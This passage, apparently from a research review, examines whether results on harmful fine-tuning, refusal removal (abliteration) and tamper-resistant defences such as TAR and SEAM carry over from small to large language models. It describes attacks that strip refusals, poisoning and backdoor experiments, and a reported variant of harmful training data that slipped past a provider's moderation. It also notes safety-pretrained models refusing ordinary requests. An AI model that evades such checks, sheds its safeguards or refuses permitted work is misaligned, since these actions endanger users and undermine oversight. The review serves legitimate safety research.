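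Without Gemma 2, the size trend is significant for all three kinds of contamination after every pass, except for a borderline result for code after the first. This result may be the better guide if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever Google did. But dropping the one family that doesn't fit, after seeing the results, will always make a trend look more consistent. Someone with a new model family can't assume it will behave like the other seven.

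### What moderation hid in the GPT models

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned to give harmful answers to a moderate degree. OpenAI tested the models after training and blocked every version of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o trained on data contaminated with harmful answers, so nobody knows how much those two learned. After training on one-sided news, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. Most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest level of contamination.

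Moderation stopped 15 of the 30 runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 14 of them only after training had finished. It was also inconsistent, allowing one GPT-4o run on ordinary book text and blocking another, and it missed GPT-4o's strong political bias. Bowen and colleagues then found a variation on the harmful data that passed the checks. After training on it, GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful requests in that form fell from 94% to 4%.

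These results can't extend the size trend to closed models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the models' sizes and the missing scores are for the newest models on the refusal test. The results do show that fine-tuning can teach a closed model harmful behavior much as it does an open model. Whether a customer can use the fine-tuned model depends on the checks around it, which studies of open weights don't cover.

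More capable models may also be vulnerable to kinds of fine-tuning that weaker models cannot learn from. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 learned from disguised harmful data but GPT-3.5 did not.

### How harmful a model can become

*TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, comes closer to measuring final harmfulness. It tests 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and changes them in nine ways: six use harmful fine-tuning, two use fine-tuning on harmless data, and one alters a model's internal activations without changing its weights. Most of the scores come from a 40-trial search for the most harmful result, so a model that learns slowly has a fair chance to catch up.

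Hossain and colleagues discarded from their search any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. A model that began at 50% had to stay at 45% or above. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful after full fine-tuning would have been of little use to anyone, because its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, not far above guessing.

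Even with the cap, all 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning differed only modestly, averaging between 0.76 and 0.84 across all the models. The attack on internal activations was relatively weak against models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Hossain and colleagues then tried two larger models, with 30 trials per search:

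| Model family | Attack | 8 billion parameters | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | Harmful low-rank fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Qwen3 | Harmful low-rank fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | A second harmful fine-tuning attack | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

In the first two rows, larger models appear to end up more harmful, but an attacker would use whichever attack works best. For Qwen3, that is the second attack, under which the difference disappears. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 0.88 under its most effective attack, which halves the apparent gap to the 70-billion-parameter model, though other attacks might have pushed the larger model above 0.93. Scores cannot exceed 1, which left little room for an increase.

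Three comparisons are too few to establish a trend, and Hossain and colleagues call these runs preliminary, but they make it unlikely that size alone protects a model. A refusal always scores 0, so a score of 0.93 means that the 70-billion-parameter model refused at most 7% of the requests. In *RefusalGuard*, Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost most of their refusals. The loss of refusals found in small open models seems to transfer well to larger ones, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

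Accidental damage is harder to predict. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, only the 1-billion-parameter model was more harmful on average than at the start, and the two 8-billion-parameter models were back to about their original level. In *TamperBench*, by contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. The two studies use different training data and scoring methods, and they also differ in which fine-tuned version of a model they report. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful version from each search, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues followed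 training to the point where a developer would probably stop.

### Opposite effects of post-training

*TamperBench* includes base and post-trained versions of the same models, so comparing them shows whether post-training makes a model harder to corrupt. Post-training seemed to make Qwen3 models slightly harder to corrupt, but it made Llama 3 models easier to corrupt. The table gives average scores after malicious attacks, as graded by a small judge model that Hossain and colleagues used to check their main results. This judge generally gives lower scores than their main judge, but the pattern is the same.

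| Parameters | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct | Qwen3 base | Qwen3 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | – | – | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 | – | – |
| 1.7 billion | – | – | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 | – | – |
| 4 billion | – | – | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

In Llama 3, the base and Instruct versions with 8 billion parameters both refused about 10% of the time after the attacks. The Instruct version scored higher for harmfulness because instruction training had made it a better assistant. Its answers were slightly more specific and convincing, while the base models often continued writing the user's request instead of answering it. In Qwen3, post-training left some extra refusals at 4 billion parameters (15%, against 9% for the base model), but almost none at 8 billion (11% against 10%).

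Both effects are small at 8 billion parameters, at 0.03 in either direction. The smallest Llama pair shows a difference of 0.17, and a researcher who tested only that pair might have concluded that instruction training is a serious hazard. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen pair shows a difference of 0.13 in the opposite direction. Neither result is a good guide even to the 8-billion-parameter models in the same family.

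### Defences under a thorough search

Tamper-resistant training did little against these attacks. Of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Hossain and colleagues tested, only the one defended with TAR was clearly harder to corrupt. TAR cut the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, and the model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% without the defence. But TAR also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Using a grader that accepted answers in the wrong format raised that only to 24%. Another defence, CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks.

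The seven defences that Hossain and colleagues applied themselves, to three models with 8 billion parameters, did no better:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.
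- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Some of these methods' developers assumed a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned two of the defences against a milder attack. Booster then cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B with the same tuning procedure. The two models are the same size, so something in their training must account for most of the difference. Against the full-strength attack, the score was still 0.82 or above with every tuned defence.

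None of these defences has a *TamperBench* result on a model larger than 8 billion parameters. The failures probably transfer to larger models better than the successes do. If larger models learn harmful behaviour at least as quickly as smaller ones, a defence that fails at 8 billion parameters is unlikely to work at 70 billion. Booster's success on Qwen3-8B did not carry over even to another model of the same size.

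### Better answers from larger models

Under fine-tuning too, small models can look resistant just because they are less capable. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76 and the one with 8 billion averaged 0.84, though they refused almost equally often (12% and 10%). Since refusals score 0, dividing each average by the share of requests answered gives the approximate quality of the answers:

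0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 0.86 and 0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93

If the smaller model had refused only 10% of the time, it would have scored about 0.78. Refusals therefore account for roughly 0.02 of the 0.08 gap, and the larger model's better answers account for the rest.

More fine-tuning does not always produce a more useful model. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that a small amount of fine-tuning made harmful requests much more likely to succeed and left general ability mostly intact, while longer fine-tuning damaged it much more. In Llama 2, Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over ordinary instructions did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, probably because the model was getting worse at answering anything.

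Automatic judges can miss this damage. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, some models began to answer safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Researchers who looked only at those labels would have wrongly concluded that the models had become dangerous.

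StrongREJECT has the opposite weakness with large models, because its fairly easy requests can't register much of what a frontier system would add. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on WMDP

If harmful fine-tuning leaves two models each answering 95% of dangerous requests, and their WMDP accuracies are 40% and 80%, multiplying the two rates gives scores of 0.38 and 0.76. A measure of refusals alone would rate the models the same. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the difference in this score with and without safeguards grew with size in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions is only a rough stand-in for real help. Still, an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model can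 give a fair idea of how completely fine-tuning removes refusals in a larger model but badly underestimate how much harm follows.

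## Separating the effect of size from the effect of training recipe

A company's small and large models usually differ in more than size. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). If the larger model refuses harmful requests more reliably, either its size or its additional training data could be the reason. This problem, called confounding, affects most size trends in commercial model families.

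### Recipes that change with size

Distillation can make the training of small and large models differ more than the amount of data does. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning, for the flagship models with 32 and 235 billion parameters. The six smaller models skipped these stages and were instead trained to imitate the flagships, which took about a tenth of the computing time. When *TamperBench* compared Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters, it was therefore comparing a distilled model with one that may have been its teacher.

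The training recipe also changes with size in Llama 3. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that Meta made the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling the result. The paper also notes that Google distilled the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which makes that family's exception to the size trend harder to interpret.

A simple model shows why more testing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a model's attack success rate y, in percentage points, is

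y = a + b × log N + c × Z

where N is the number of parameters, the logarithm is to base 10, and Z is 1 for a distilled model and 0 otherwise. If a company sells a small distilled model and an undistilled one ten times larger, the larger model's rate minus the smaller one's is b − c. Say the larger model's rate is 10 points lower. Size could explain the whole gap (b = −10, c = 0), or distillation could (b = 0, c = 10). It is even possible that size makes attacks easier and distillation hides it (b = 5, c = 15). Trying thousands more harmful requests would measure the gap more precisely without showing which explanation is right.

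### Families trained alike at every size

The Pythia models avoid most of this problem. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of every size on the same text in the same order. They also kept design choices consistent, even where they expected this to make the small models perform somewhat worse. The main exceptions are settings such as the learning rate, which they adjusted to size.

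Nearly halfway through training, the accuracy of models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. Smaller models showed little of this effect. A researcher with only the models up to 1.4 billion parameters would have missed it, and different training data can't explain the difference between the larger and smaller models.

Using "the same recipe" for models of different sizes can mean training them on the same amount of text or on the same amount per parameter, but not both. Pythia keeps the total fixed, which gives the 70-million-parameter model roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter model 25. Keeping the ratio constant instead would mean training the larger models on more text.

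Pythia is also limited for misuse research because its models have had no refusal training. Commercial families have realistic safety training, but their developers often disclose too little about it. Howe and colleagues faced this trade-off when they compared Pythia with Qwen2.5. They suspect that robustness changed less with size in Qwen2.5 partly because larger models generated much of its training text.

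### How pooling families can reverse a trend

Comparing models from several companies can be even more misleading. In this invented example, company A does little safety training and sells mostly small models, while company B does a lot and sells mostly large ones. The figures are attack success rates.

| Parameters | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 60% | – |
| 3 billion | 65% | – |
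| 10 billion | 70% | 20% |
| 30 billion | – | 25% |
| 100 billion | – | 30% |

Within each family, attacks succeed more often as models grow, by 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. But a line fitted to all six models falls by 20 points for each tenfold increase. Company B's safety training causes that fall, though someone who saw only the fitted line would attribute it to size. At 10 billion parameters, where both companies have a model, the difference in recipe changes the attack success rate by 50 points.

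Bowen and colleagues guarded against this by giving each family its own constant, which would recover the correct 10-point rise here. But a family constant removes only differences that apply to every model in the family, so it would not help if company A had distilled its smallest model and trained the others from scratch.

Comparisons of real models often fail to separate size from training recipe. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), the largest of five open models, with 70 billion parameters, complied least with harmful requests, and the smallest, with 12 billion, complied most. The order was fairly stable across seven subject areas, so the differences between models are probably real. But the five models came from different developers and had different data and safety training, so the paper rightly does not attribute the differences to size.

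A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models and reports a median violation rate of 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open ones. Closed models also tend to differ from open ones in developer, age and size, so hiding the weights is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

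### What each kind of study can measure

For a safeguard, the main question is whether its effect changes with size. The earlier equation needs one more term for this:

y = a + b × log N + c × Z + d × Z × log N

Z is now 1 for a model with the safeguard and 0 for one without it, so the safeguard's effect at size N is c + d × log N. If d is zero, the effect is the same at every size, and a finding from a small model transfers in full. For the invented defence A, whose benefit shrank from 60 points at 8 billion parameters to 20 at 400 billion, d is about 24 points per tenfold increase in size.

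A study that varies safety training at one model size can measure the safeguard's effect at that size, but not how the effect changes with size (d). Comparing models of different sizes within a family measures the effect of size (b), provided that the training recipe really is constant. Estimating d requires at least four models, one with the safeguard and one without it at each of two sizes.

Biderman and colleagues showed how to make this kind of controlled change. They reran the last part of pretraining for some Pythia models with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, which reduced measured gender bias. Doing the same with safety data at several model sizes would be an excellent test of transfer. But training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 41 times as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text, so researchers have mostly used only one small size.

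### Different safety training at one size

Training recipe can have a large effect even when model size is fixed. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data, then gave them all similar post-training that included examples of refusals. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

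| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Original mixture | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with warnings and context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus material explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |

Size cannot explain any of these differences. Before the mathematics training, the ordinary and safety-pretrained models that Maini and colleagues compared both had attack success rates near zero. A standard refusal test would have rated them about the same, even though one was much more fragile. Such a test could also miss a difference in recipe between two models of different sizes.

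Maini and colleagues also inserted tags into harmful passages during pretraining, then had the model avoid text it associated with the tag. This reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they added the tags only during post-training. The stage at which a model is trained on safety data can therefore matter as much as the data itself.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked at timing more closely. They again used models with 1.7 billion parameters, and introduced the safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until that point, the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest before further fine-tuning, and those that started at about 20% held up best after training on mathematics.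 With generation that steered away from the harmfulness tag, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

This experiment also has a confound, because a model that starts safety training earlier sees more safety data. But robustness did not rise steadily with the amount of data, so amount alone can't explain the results. Ranking recipes by how much safety training they include is also hard, because the best recipe depended on how the finished model generated text.

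Absolute attack success rates may not be comparable between research groups, even on similar tests. On a set of unfinished harmful texts that Maini and colleagues released, their ordinary base model had an attack success rate of 44%. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), an ordinary base model had a rate of 9.89% on the same benchmark, and adding safety reflections to pretraining cut this to 2.92% or 1.01%, depending on the version. The gap between the two base models is larger than the improvement in the second paper. Differences in data, size or scoring might explain the gap.

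Safety pretraining may also make a model refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no such effect on 300 harmless requests that sounded risky. But *Beyond Safe Data* gives examples of their model refusing ordinary requests, including one on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate for a trip to Japan. A recipe that produces refusals like this will score better on any test that uses only harmful requests.

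Other researchers have tested whether these recipes survive direct tampering. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) examined the same family of 1.7-billion-parameter models after abliteration, which edits a model to suppress its refusals. The model trained on the full combination of safety data kept its refusals best, while the model that had refused the most harmful requests before the edit lost many of its refusals. Each model was tested on only 50 harmful requests, so small differences between recipes mean little.

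### Twenty-four open models

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) studied the same kind of tampering in 24 open models, from 0.6 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Model size poorly predicted how much the refusal rate fell. It fell by 22.8 percentage points in the largest model and not at all in one with 123 billion parameters.

The most striking gap was within Qwen3, where the 8-billion-parameter model lost 38.9 points and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 1.4. These models are close in size, and Alibaba distilled both by the same process, so neither size nor the published recipe explains the difference. Hadetskyi and colleagues describe susceptibility as specific to the model. This description fits the data, but it means nobody can yet predict the result for an untested model.

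They found that the type of safety training was the strongest predictor. This is suggestive, but it almost amounts to saying that the developer was the strongest predictor. Of the eight training categories in their list of models, only one includes models from more than one developer. One category contains only Meta's models, for instance, and another only Alibaba's. Anything else that a developer does consistently, such as its choice of pretraining data, would produce the same pattern.

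The categories are also rough. Hadetskyi and colleagues classify all six of their Qwen3 models under a single reinforcement learning method, but Alibaba says four of them were distilled. They also describe this group as consistently hard to strip of refusals, although it includes the 8-billion-parameter model that lost 38.9 points.

Measuring resistance by the drop in refusal rate can make small models look resistant. A model that initially refuses 30% of harmful requests can lose at most 30 percentage points, and Hadetskyi and colleagues note that the smallest Qwen3 model was not very safe before they changed it. They also note that other methods can remove refusals from some of the models that resisted theirs. Agnihotri and colleagues used a different procedure and found no loss of refusals in a Qwen3 model. Resistance therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the model.

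A model's age is also an unreliable guide to whether its refusals can be removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that whether refusals survived removal attempts depended on the pair, the method and the budget, not on generation alone.

### Mixture-of-experts models

"Size" is ambiguous when comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K2, the largest of the 24 models, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. It is about 30 times larger than the dense Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters if we count total parameters, but the same size if we count those used per token.

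Hadetskyi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models kept somewhat more of their refusals on average than dense models, though the two groups overlapped considerably. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models spread refusal across more of the network. But every model in the study with more than 123 billion parameters was a mixture of experts, so the comparison partly reflects size.

The two most closely matched models are Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and its 32-billion-parameter dense model. Both fell into the middle of three susceptibility groups, which gives no sign that architecture has a large effect. Even this match is imperfect, because Alibaba distilled the mixture-of-experts model and put the dense one through the full post-training.

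### Distillation and reasoning training

There is little direct evidence about how distillation affects refusals, although developers could produce it. For *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained two 2-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one by distillation, and the distilled model had better general performance. Giving both models identical safety training and then testing their refusals would have isolated the effect of distillation on safety.

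*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* comes closer to testing for a hidden effect. It compares two models with the same architecture and about 1.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, one trained from scratch and the other distilled. Both scored 0.831 on a measure of how well their internal activations separate true statements from false ones, so distillation had no visible effect on this property. But the models also learned from different data, which could have cancelled out an effect of distillation, and the result may not hold for refusal.

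Reasoning training is harder to isolate because developers usually add it along with other changes. Qwen3 partly solves this because the same weights can answer with or without written reasoning. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* switches reasoning on and off, which shows the effect of reasoning during an answer. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both settings.

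Testers also have to allow for random variation in a model's reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes generating five chains of reasoning for each request and five answers from each chain. This separates requests that a model nearly always refuses from those where the outcome depends on which chain it writes. Testers who compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one using a single answer per request could mistake that variation for an effect of training.

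## Training methods meant to survive changes to the weights

Tamper-resistant training tries to shape how a model behaves after an attacker changes its weights, whereas ordinary safety training shapes the model as released. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

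### How TAR works

TAR starts from a model with a conventional safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard makes the model's internal activations on the forget set resemble random noise. TAR then repeats a four-step cycle, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become, using harmful text it did not train on.
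3. Work out how the original weights should change to make the simulated attack fail.
4. Add a loss that preserves ordinary ability, and update the original weights using both.

The developer is looking for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ, D_retain)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a chosen collection of simulated attackers. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy is still harmless on D_TR, the harmful text held back for testing. L_retain measures damage on ordinary text, D_retain. The two λs are numbers that set how much each goal counts. The second loss has two parts:

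L_retain = average over x in D_retain of [L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token of a text x. The other part penalises any difference between the model's internal activations on that text, h_θ(x), and those it had before tamper-resistance training, h_0(x).

Step 3 is hard to do exactly because changing the original weights also changes how the attack moves them. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose one weight starts at 2.0, the attack moves it to 2.5, and the copy would be less harmful at 2.6. TAR then raises the original weight slightly from 2.0, assuming the attack would still add 0.5.

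The choice of harm measure matters a great deal. Earlier work tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss quickly fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore uses entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its predictions evenly over every possible next token. Trained this way, the model eventually kept its entropy high throughout the 64 simulated steps. For refusals, L_TR instead rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

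### SEAM and circuit breakers

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. Its loss is

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

where g_a and g_b are the gradients for harmful and harmless examples, meaning the directions in which a small change to the weights raises each loss fastest. If the cosine between them is −1, they point in opposite directions, and every step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its harmless ones worse. L_ul raises the model's starting loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_up trains the model to refuse, and α and β are weights like TAR's λs.

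SEAM takes much less computation because it does not simulate an attack. An exact update would involve a second derivative for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10^19 of them in a model with 8 billion parameters, so Wang and colleagues estimate the update by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights. Each update then takes about six gradient computations. In their tests on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the model stayed fairly harmless after weak attacks and became close to useless after strong ones.

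*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a training method that pushes a model's internal activations for harmful content away from their original pattern, so that the model should be unable to continue a harmful answer. The training includes no simulated fine-tuning, and the method gives little protection against actual fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared defences, harmful requests to the circuit-breaker model succeeded 1.4% of the time before tampering and 84.8% after it, compared with 14.7% and 72.5% for the ordinary model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that the original paper may have overestimated the method's robustness to attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

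### TAR's results at 8 billion parameters

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly as a way to keep dangerous knowledge inaccessible. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best earlier method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
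| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

On these averages, TAR does far better than all earlier methods. The improvement clearly came from simulating attacks, since biosecurity accuracy climbed back to 61.6% with the initial safeguard alone. The defended model could also still learn harmless subjects, as fine-tuning it on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its biosecurity score by only 2. However, TAR lowered scores on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted subject by an average of 10.6 points.

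Biosecurity accuracy varied widely around the average. It stayed at 25% or below in 13 of the 26 attacks but rose above 50% in six. The most effective attack, which is the one an attacker would use, raised it to 68%, almost the undefended level. That attack belonged to a type that TAR had not simulated during training. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR against the missing type for another attack, accuracy after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR's protection seems to depend heavily on which attacks the developer thought of.

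The refusal version of TAR was much less effective. It cut the success rate of harmful requests after tampering from 72.5% to 63.9%, but raised the rate before tampering from 14.7% to 31.4%.

### The re-evaluation and the reply

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim and a similar one for RepNoise, using the models that each defence's developers had released. RepNoise is a defence that pushes activations on harmful content towards noise.

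Their simplest change was to rerun the same attacks with the training data in a different random order. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks they repeated failed completely and that the third restored biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. When they ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so they had not been misreported, but a single run was a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve in five tries. RepNoise had the same weakness.

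Other small changes also overturned the results. Attacks became more consistent when Qi and colleagues switched to widely used training software or slightly altered the training schedule, with hardly any extra compute. The first TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when they asked the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answer.

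Fine-tuning on data with no dangerous content also brought much of the knowledge back, so it must still have been in the model. This is the main argument for removing dangerous text before pretraining, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. If so, there is little reason to expect the same instability in a larger model trained differently.

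In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues replied that their ordinary training text had contained a good deal of forget-set material. When they removed this material and retrained the model, the weakness to chat format went away, which Qi and colleagues confirmed. Tamirisa and colleagues also traced the narrow range of their original results to a software bug that had let the defence train on the same data orders the test attacks then used. With the bug fixed, protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

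The final paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, a tenth or less of the original figure. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated ran for 1,000 steps, more than the final paper claims to resist. But Qi and colleagues ran those attacks on the retrained model, at the TAR team's request, and the model still failed. The reply also leaves the worst-case problem unsolved, since the 68% result came from an attack of 500 steps, which is within the claimed range.

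Retraining with TAR also had serious side effects. The model often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. Its accuracy was 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% without TAR, and 21.1% on programming problems, compared with 54.7%. Qi and colleagues found a much smaller drop, from 65.7% to 55.0%, on the multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the TAR paper used as its main measure of ordinary ability.

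Side effects like these can look like safety. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) scored 11 models throughout a series of attacks. Each score was the model's safety, measured as the share of biosecurity questions it got wrong, multiplied by its accuracy on ordinary questions. The TAR model had a high safety score of 0.917 but came last overall. Random guessing would score about 0.75 for safety, so TAR's higher figure suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

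Newer defences have had similar trouble. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, not including TAR or SEAM, on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and continued each attack for longer than usual. The model became more harmful in all 72 defended runs, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. After the most aggressive training, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version scored 0.528. This is consistent with *TamperBench*, in which Hossain and colleagues found that no defence withstood a thorough search.

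The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had reduced the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began, and Zloczower and colleagues note that a still longer attack might have broken the defence.

### Safeguarded models at three sizes

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, provide a rare comparison of these defences at different sizes. They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama models and attacked them by a method that involves no fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded was:

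| Model | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 68% | 59% | 85% |
| SEAM | 38% | 41% | 73% |
| TAR | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Attack success rose with model size under both defences, but this alone doesn't show that the defences weaken with scale, because the attack also worked best on the largest undefended model. Compared with undefended models of the same size, SEAM cut attack success by 30 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 18 at 3 billion and 12 at 8 billion, a steady decline. TAR cut it by 52, 37 and 59 points, with no consistent decline.

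Three model sizes below 10 billion parameters, spanning only an eightfold range, can't establish how either defence changes with scale. A line through SEAM's results at 1 and 8 billion parameters, with size on a logarithmic scale, would reach 139% attack success if extended to 405 billion. Attack success can't exceed 100%, so the trend must bend somewhere, but three points are too few to show where.

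The models also differ in more than size. Meta distilled the two smaller ones, so SEAM's sharpest rise, between 3 and 8 billion parameters, coincides with a change in the training recipe. When training with TAR, Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, and adjusted the number to avoid too many refusals of harmless requests. They also tried more variations on each request when a model had more layers, so larger models faced more attempts. With a slightly different version of the attack, SEAM did worst at 3 billion parameters, where 80% of requests succeeded, compared with 73% at 8 billion.

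Dahlgren and Muhamed found no link between size and tamper resistance in their 11 models, but this evidence doesn't help much because all the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and most had no added defence.

### What simulated attacks would cost on a larger model

Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed to scale up as one of TAR's main limitations. Each update takes 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning, a measurement of harm at perhaps every fourth step, and a calculation of the retain loss. That makes about 81 gradient computations per update, compared with one in ordinary fine-tuning, or roughly 61,000 over 750 updates. The total would be far higher if they didn't already treat each simulated run as a series of attacks of different lengths.

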